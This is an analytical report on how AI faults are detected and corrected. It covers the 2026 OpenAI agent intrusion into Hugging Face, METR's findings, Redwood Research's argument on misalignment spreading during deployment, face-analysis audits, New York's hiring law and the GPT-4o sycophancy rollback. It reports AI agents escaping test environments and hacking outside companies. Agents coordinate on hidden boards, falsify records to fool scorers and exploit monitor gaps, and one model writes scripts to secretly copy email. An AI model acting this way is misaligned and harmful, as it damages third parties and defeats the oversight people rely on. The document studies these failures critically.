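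OpenAI repaired only part of the setting and still had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, so this was not a clean experiment. A more thorough repair might have worked. After 20 July the company removed the shared service from that research environment, but it also shut down the model, so nobody knows how the model would have responded.

A later discovery suggests that the habit did not depend on one service. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that outside researchers found another board, which OpenAI's agents had started in May on an obscure German wiki. It held roughly 18,000 messages, some about ways to cheat on tests. If a company blocks one channel, its agents may just switch to another.

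### Tests that Irregular misconfigured

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed hacking incidents during tests of their models. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has too, in a case it describes as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Irregular Security, an Israeli company, oversaw the tests. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported in November 2026. He said that the controls meant to isolate the models were not set up as intended, that the models had not subverted any safeguards, and that his company fixed the problem the same day.

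Lahav has an interest in this explanation, because a mistake that his security company can fix in a day does less damage to its business than a fundamental problem with testing such models, even if admitting the mistake is embarrassing. He has also given few technical details, even in an 11,000-word post about AI security he published in August. But Bloomberg cites some security experts who think correctly configured controls might have prevented some of the breaches.

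According to Lahav, these cases differ from the Hugging Face intrusion because Irregular left its test environments open by mistake, whereas OpenAI had tested its environment beforehand and the agents got out through weaknesses that nobody knew about. "Misconfiguration" therefore describes Irregular's cases better. A checklist could prevent Irregular from repeating its mistake, but it can't cover weaknesses that nobody has discovered.

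The misconfiguration in Irregular's tests explains how the models could reach the internet, but not necessarily why, in some cases, they went on to hack into external websites and other computer systems. If they thought that everything within reach was part of the exercise, the faulty setting explains their behaviour too. But they might have realised that the systems belonged to outsiders and carried on. Lahav's statement doesn't settle this. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

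Four developers reported similar incidents, but these may not be four independent warnings, because one contractor's mistake can explain why so many models got out at around the same time. The models' behavior after they got out is better evidence of a common tendency, because different companies had trained them. To measure that tendency, researchers would need to know how often a model had internet access by mistake and did nothing harmful with it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is enough to rule out a freak event, but researchers can't calculate a rate without also knowing how often agents behaved properly in similar situations.

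### Why access led to an intrusion

An agent could not have entered Hugging Face's systems if its environment had contained it. This is the best argument for treating the intrusion as a failure of the setting, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how models work internally. OpenAI could also have stopped the tests on 27 June or after 5 July. Ending a run works on a persistent model as well as on a cautious one, if somebody decides to do it in time. Nothing OpenAI has reported suggests that its agents resisted being shut down in late July, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' claim that people could control them.

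In practice, though, telling a developer to use a secure environment helps little if the developer can't tell whether it is secure. OpenAI thought its environment was secure, and thought so again after the repair. Judging security gets harder as models become better at finding unknown weaknesses. A developer also has to notice a problem before it can end a run, and Hugging Face noticed this intrusion before OpenAI did.

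Agents used their access to attack another company. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in because they expected it to help with cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

That figure comes from agents that had already been cheating together, so it is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% of them used the board. Some agents that found it refused to take part. One called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." These agents had the same access as the attackers, so something else must explain the difference in behavior. The cause may have been as slight as which messages an agent read first, so the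 difference doesn't necessarily mean that some agents had better values than others.

In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos gives the broadest explanation of the attack, which is that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers explicitly train them otherwise. The refusals also count against this as a full explanation, unless OpenAI had trained the model to show some restraint, which is quite possible. Cappos adds that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. This would help explain why OpenAI resumed testing so quickly, but the company has published nothing to show that rivals influenced the decision.

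The agents' treatment of their own records bears more directly on catastrophic misalignment. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications METR saw were small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were therefore attempting to defeat a check on their work, not to escape human control. People will increasingly rely on automated checks to supervise capable models, and those checks would be much less useful if agents tried to defeat them.

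METR's evidence is strongest on the agents' reasoning. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that were often wrong. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, although they say they noted any redactions important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about the models' part in the intrusion, and the public has to rely largely on OpenAI for information about the company's own part.

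### Aims that change during deployment

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI could start out with largely harmless motivations and acquire dangerous ones while people are using it. This questions the assumption, made so far in the dispute, that a model has its aims before deployment and the setting determines how much harm they can do. For example, an unusually ambitious task might lead one copy of a model to adopt a goal that never appeared in tests. That copy could pass the goal on through shared code, stored notes or text on the internet, without any change to the model's weights.

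Redwood's post gives a reason to expect ambitious long-term goals to spread more than others: an agent with such a goal benefits if other agents work towards it too, so it has a motive to recruit them. The post also argues that this could happen with less capable AI than the more familiar scenario in which a model hides a bad goal throughout training, since a model that hasn't yet acquired a bad goal has nothing to hide from its testers.

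A rough calculation shows why testers might miss it. Suppose one run in 10,000 produces such a goal. Testers who try 1,000 isolated runs have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A company that then runs 20,000 agents has about an 86% chance of getting at least one, and if the agents can communicate, one may be enough. METR traced the main message board in July to a single agent stuck on an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 others were using it.

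Redwood's post doesn't discuss the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI's fourth pattern, in which agents adopt goals from one another, is similar. One agent hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. This looks like a change of aim, though the sacrifice was often small. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little of their allowance left, and some volunteers already expected the scorer to reject them.

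The agents in July shared a plan for cheating on a test, which was also far from a lasting ambition. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the runs ended on 12 July, and what remained was mostly access. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights, but this doesn't show that they had taken on the earlier agents' goals.

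Redwood cites Grok's references to itself as "MechaHitler" as an example of a trait that spread through posts on X. Because deleting an instruction stopped the behaviour, any spread through posts was probably a secondary cause. Redwood thinks consistent hostility is still quite unlikely to arise this way, because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. That judgement may need revising for groups of agents, since METR found that the July agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone.

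If Redwood is right, people can still repair a model and its setting separately, by changing the weights or the permissions, but they can't always tell which of the two an aim comes from. The agent that hesitated was trying to do something different after it read "GO", though its weights hadn't changed. A developer that tests a model alone, as most do, would learn only how it behaves before such a message arrives.

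When Redwood's post appeared, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report that had explicitly considered misalignment spreading during deployment. Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos wasn't good enough at carrying out long plans unnoticed. Redwood accepts this for Mythos but doesn't expect it to hold for long. Redwood asks companies to assess whether a model's motivations stay stable during use instead of assuming that they do. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports a similar point about the July tests from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi said that OpenAI had relied on one assessment of the model's intent at the start, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. He said that each new capability an agent acquires should prompt a decision about whether to let the agent continue.

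## Audits that checked whether failures were fixed

OpenAI repaired its test environment in July 2026, but the repair failed within about a day of the tests resuming. Companies often announce repairs, but outsiders can confirm them only by retesting the system. A few researchers and officials have done this for deployed AI, or have at least checked whether anyone could demand a repair.

### Retesting face analysis

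In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Their study, Gender Shades, covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named them in February 2018.

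Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. They used the same photographs, which the companies had not seen, and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. In the table, the gap is each product's error rate on the group where it did worst minus its error rate on the group where it did best.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap in points, 2017 | Gap in points, 2018 |
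|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

In 2018, Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. The earlier audit had not named these two companies, and their error rates were roughly the same as those of the companies it had named, measured 15 months before.

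This comparison is evidence about incentives because the fault was evidently fixable. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. The improvements seem to have come mostly from more varied training data, which Amazon could presumably have afforded too. Amazon could also have read Gender Shades, so its inaction probably had more to do with lacking a pressing reason to act than with lacking the means. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once added to the pressure, since none would want to be the only one that had not improved.

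The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The researchers also didn't pick companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos fits the explanation badly, because it appeared to take the problem seriously without being named and still had a large gap. The named companies also received detailed results as well as bad publicity, so the comparison can't separate the effects of information and embarrassment. Sending private results to some randomly chosen companies and publishing the results of others would separate them.

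IBM's own figures show why the retest had to be independent. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women in its version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

### Fixes that cover only what was tested

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. In gender classification, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which earlier audits had named. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. Amazon's improvement is a second sign that publicity gets failures fixed, although the celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than the earlier set.

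Raji and colleagues also asked the products to estimate people's ages, which the earlier audits had not done. On this task, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, compared with 11 for Clarifai. The researchers say this may mean that audits give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test. If so, an audit score is a proxy that companies can improve without fixing similar failures on untested tasks.

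A less cynical explanation is that age is harder to estimate than gender, which left more room for a gap. Amazon's product got age right only 58% of the time, even with an eight-year margin. Without an earlier test on age, nobody can tell whether the companies had neglected the problem or had already reduced it. Either way, customers would have been wrong to take the gender results as proof that the software was now fair. Some critics also object to any software that guesses gender, because it excludes transgender and non-binary people, so they don't consider a more accurate version a fix.

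### Four steps of correction

Fixing a fault depends on four conditions. Somebody has to notice the fault, and whoever controls the system has to accept that it caused the harm, be able to fix it, and have a reason to do so. If each condition were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, people would fix only about 41% of faults.

Outside researchers found the problem in face analysis, and publicity gave the companies a reason to fix it. They accepted the findings and were able to act on them. Amazon and Kairos seem to have lacked such a reason in 2018, though inability could also explain Kairos's case, since it is a small company. Public audits did not detect the age gap until 2019.

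### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and co-authors checked what employers had published by that autumn. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

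The 95% of employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them be covered, and each employer decides for itself whether it is. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers were covered, but only 9% if 200 were. Wright and co-authors call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit was required. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

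The audits that employers did publish had suspiciously good results. They report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects people from one group by the rate for the most favoured group. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were that low. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

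The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day for not publishing an audit, but publishing a bad result could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The employers with the most biased tools therefore had the strongest reason to withhold their audits. The law also doesn't require an employer that publishes a bad result to fix the tool. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which would remove the tool's bias, though whoever replaced it might also be biased.

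The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city agency responsible for enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on such rules, has an interest in making the risk sound serious, but its figures come from the official audit.

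The agency agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but the city's response to earlier advice suggests it may not fully do so. In 2023 the Comptroller advised the city on governing its own use of AI, and his office checked again in 2026. By April the city had only partly carried out the advice (City & State, 2026). It had written definitions and preliminary guidance, formed a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. But some assessments were still voluntary, and the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. The delay came after the city had accepted that there was a problem, but slow progress alone doesn't show whether it lacked staff or interest.

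### Reports from outsiders

People outside a company find many of its faults, but they need somewhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting security weaknesses, and only 18% explicitly recognised weaknesses specific to AI. Companies tended to update their policies after researchers and real incidents had exposed a type of problem. The policies also concentrated on technical weaknesses, whereas most public incidents concern harmful content. A company can therefore reject a report of real harm because its policy doesn't cover it.

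In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Some flaws affect several companies' models, but recipients don't pass reports on by default, so whoever finds such a flaw has to tell each company separately.

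The forms also leave out information that developers need to make a repair. Claude may behave differently on Anthropic's website, through another company's software or inside a product such as Cursor, but most forms record only the model's name, not where it was used. The developer may then struggle to tell whether the fault is in the model or its setting, and so whether the developer or the deployer should act. Longpre and colleagues propose their own reporting system to solve these problems, so they have some interest in finding them. They compared forms and policies but did not measure how quickly companies responded.

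Response times are better recorded for ordinary software than for AI. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 security advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a weakness. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest that many vendors work to the deadline, which gives critics of AI developers a reason to ask for a similar deadline.

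These medians cover only the weaknesses that vendors fixed. When people sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of them. The typical report in that group was never fixed, so it has no repair time to include in a median. This low rate predates language models, but *SoK* warns that AI could now produce more reports than maintainers can handle. Finding more faults would then achieve little, because progress would be limited by maintainers' ability to fix them.

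The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that correction will get harder as people hand more over to AI. Repair times for weaknesses in ordinary software show no sign of this, as they stayed roughly constant over ten years. But vendors still control this code and know how to change it, so the figures are a poor test of whether an organisation could take decisions back from an AI system.

### Faults that return

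A repeated failure is good evidence that a repair did not work or that nobody attempted one. The AI Incident Database has a label for events that resemble an earlier incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines these as events with similar causes, harms and system characteristics. But people have to link the events by hand, and a similar event at a different company is weak evidence of whether the first company fixed its system.

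Counts of repeated failures can be too high or too low. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of one incident can appear as a new one. Many harms never reach the news. A company that appears only once in a database may have fixed its fault, or journalists may have lost interest.

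Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They found that some types of incident recurred, including crashes of Tesla cars (41 incidents), but did not calculate how often a fault returned after a repair.

They also checked the 163 news reports that the database's editors had marked as containing an official response, and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Some contained reactions from victims or politicians. Others contained statements to journalists or regulators, in which companies often blamed a third party or the user. For example, when a hospital found that a tool for predicting sepsis made many more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it to their own practice. The spokesperson may have been partly right, because a tool's settings can cause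 such errors, but the developer and the customer can each use this argument to leave the repair to the other.

In the few official responses, companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned or would do differently. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users. If so, a company's incentive to fix a fault depends partly on who it harms.

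*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) finds that when companies withdraw a product, they usually do so at their own discretion and without outside oversight. They don't have to explain the withdrawal or stick to it, and a similar feature may return in a modified form.

### Where correction broke down

| Case | Step that failed | How clear this is |
|---|---|---|
| Gender errors, companies named in 2018 | None on the tested task, though IBM's repair was partial | Clear, because researchers retested the products |
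| Gender errors, companies not named | Having a reason | Plausible for Amazon, less so for Kairos |
| Age errors | Noticing, or having a reason | Unclear without an earlier test |
| Bias in New York hiring tools | Noticing, because employers could withhold audits | Fairly clear, but the number of biased tools is unknown |
| New York's enforcement of its hiring law | Noticing | Clear from the Comptroller's checks |
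| New York's governance of its own AI | Ability or having a reason | Only the delay is clear |
| Flaws reported by outsiders | Noticing and accepting | Inferred from policies and forms, not outcomes |
| Harms in the AI Incident Database | Accepting the cause | Based on public statements, which may hide private repairs |
| Bulk reports of ordinary software flaws | Ability, and perhaps having a reason | The low rate is clear, the cause less so |

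The table may include many failures to notice partly because researchers can study them from outside. They can see whether an employer has published an audit, but they rarely see a company decide that a repair is too expensive. The cases also come from a handful of studies, and only the face-analysis audits tested the same products before and after a repair.

Few of the AI failures clearly persisted because no one could fix them. Microsoft greatly reduced its errors within months once it had a reason to, and an employer can stop using a biased hiring tool. With more capable AI, whether a fault can be fixed is the most disputed question, because developers may not know how to repair the model or may not get a second attempt. The audits are therefore better evidence about whether institutions would notice a dangerous fault and want to fix it than about whether anyone could.

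## Case histories of correction

Audits can show that a company fixed a fault, but they rarely show why it acted when it did. OpenAI has published unusually full accounts of two corrections, to a chatbot that flattered its users in 2025 and to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Journalists, regulators and former staff have added details less favorable to the company.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

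On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

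An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while users give them 5 and 9. If the main reward makes up 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. A change that cuts this share to 70% leaves the honest reply just ahead, at 7.1 to 6.9. A second cut, to 60%, puts the flattering reply ahead, at 7.2 to 6.8. Anyone who tested either change alone would have seen the honest reply win.

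OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate flattering replies highly, so these users' approval was poor evidence of quality.

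A month earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticised a company post about safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The decision on GPT-4o fits his description, because a few testers' impressions could not outweigh good figures.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. The fault was hard to miss because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains, they all got the same default personality. OpenAI could reverse it easily because it still had the old version.

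OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery and announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time.

### Attachment and commercial pressure

Restoring the old version removed the increase in flattery but not the underlying tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues still had to filter flattery out of GPT-4o to get a neutral chatbot for their experiments.

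Users' attachment also made the model harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that people will keep preferring a system after they learn about its faults, and this is a mild example. The version people wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025, and some of them may just have liked its tone. OpenAI's motives are also hard to separate, since restoring the model helped distressed users and kept subscribers.

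In the month OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from the company over its introduction of advertising to ChatGPT, Tech Brew (2026) reported. OpenAI says it will label advertisements and that they won't influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expects these promises to weaken and compares the company's path to Facebook's. This is a forecast, but a company that sells advertising has more reason to keep people talking to its chatbot than one that charges a flat fee.

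The quick repair of one version did not settle wider complaints about ChatGPT. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's actions after a lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had guided a teenager to suicide (Bloomberg Government, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). But in October 2026, a bipartisan group of states filed eight other lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others (Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). These cases concern ChatGPT in general, so they aren't evidence that the April update injured anyone.

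### Promises and pauses after the agent intrusions

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion more slowly, at much greater expense, and under heavy public pressure. On 24 July 2026, as AI executives demanded details, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report (Fortune, 2026). The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). In August a coalition of 15 states called for more transparency (City & State PA, 2026).

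On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August OpenAI set out new rules:

- Automatic monitors must read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or takes a test with tools.
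- Alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- Staff will have clearer rules on when to pass on a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

These rules address the summer's failures to pass on warnings and to stop the tests. The 30-minute limit would be easy to audit if someone outside the company could see the alerts.

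OpenAI also isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It says this work came "at significant cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, two days after publishing the rules, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic took similar steps after disclosing in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says it halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

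### Further incidents after the first fixes

More incidents came to light in the autumn. Some had happened before August, so they are evidence of slow detection or disclosure rather than failed repairs. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI published a disclosure policy on 16 September and then reported six more incidents under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It reported another four in October. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them for months.

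The clearest failure of the August measures came on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models until 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), while California says it lasted five (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026). The counts seem to differ because one starts with the incident and the other with OpenAI's announcement on 25 September.

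During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it affected security, but had not released a new version, so users went without the fix for months.

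OpenAI's new rules depend on its monitors, so weaknesses in the monitors matter more than most. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

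A repair can also create a new fault. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

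OpenAI became quicker to stop work. In the summer, it took 64 days after the first warning to shut down the last version of the model responsible. The September pause began on the day of the incident, if OpenAI's count of 11 days is right.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. In April 2025 the company had released a version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and it later promised to let bad behaviour block a release. Cancelling Astra is consistent with that promise.

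The decision was a smaller sacrifice than it may appear, because a model that ignores instructions is a poor product as well as a risky one. OpenAI also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched that week at a fifth of Astra's price.

### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In a passage reproduced by the newsletter thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience keeping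 aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI had just done both, but the September pause came after a model had reached the internet, and Robinson complains that the company relies too much on solving problems as they arise.

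At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

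Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It notes that the company was not more specific. Both accounts may be partly true, because somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Whichever account is right, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves, so they may tell outsiders less.

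Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. There was no sign of this by November. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that METR was then among four organisations in a pilot programme that gives outsiders access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo Research, another participant, can study only models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or its intellectual property.

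OpenAI has also placed its safety team within its research organisation. The company argues that safety staff will have a say in decisions about a model from the start. Critics reply that a team reporting to research has less power to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web.

### Whether correction follows incentives

One explanation is that organisations correct faults when it is in their interest. The table compares the two cases with three earlier ones.

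| Case | Who was harmed | Who could see the fault | Cost of delay or repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | Anyone using it | Small, because the old version was available | Withdrawn within about five days |
| Agent intrusions | Hugging Face and other organisations | At first OpenAI's staff, then the victims | Weeks of delayed training | First repair failed, then pauses and stricter monitoring |
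| Kiro outage | Amazon and users of its cloud service | Amazon and those users | Small | Amazon required peer review |
| Cursor's broken tool commands | Cursor's paying customers | Cursor | Small | Cursor says it fixed the fault |
| New York's chatbot | Business owners and their employees | Journalists and the public | Small | The city kept it running for about two years after its faults became public |

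Most of the cases in the table fit the explanation. Amazon and Cursor acted on faults that hurt their own business. New York's officials, who lost little by leaving the chatbot online, were slow to act. The GPT-4o update harmed users more than it harmed OpenAI, but it embarrassed the company and was easy to reverse.

The original decision to release that update fits less well. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so delaying it for a few weeks would probably have done the company little harm. OpenAI seems to have misjudged the update's quality because it relied on a measure that favoured flattery, and better incentives alone might not have prevented that mistake.

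The training pauses are the strongest evidence against the explanation, because OpenAI delayed its own research when it could have carried on. Yet the pauses may have been a response to public exposure. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after two days of repairs, when few people outside the company knew that its agents had compromised an internal service. It paused for much longer once the attack was public and state officials were asking questions. However, the longer pause may also have been a response to the severity of the harm, which OpenAI knew by August was far worse than it had thought.

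The pauses were also fairly short. Axios reported that the August pause lasted two weeks, which together with the 11 days in September makes 25 days. Even if OpenAI's products were delayed by all 25 days, this wouldn't show that the company would accept a delay of many months while its rivals continued.

Faults that stay private would be a better test, because publicity can't explain why a company corrects them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these cases. How OpenAI handled the unreported cases could show whether it makes costly corrections without public pressure. It has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which is a point in its favour, although it may have expected many of them to find out anyway.

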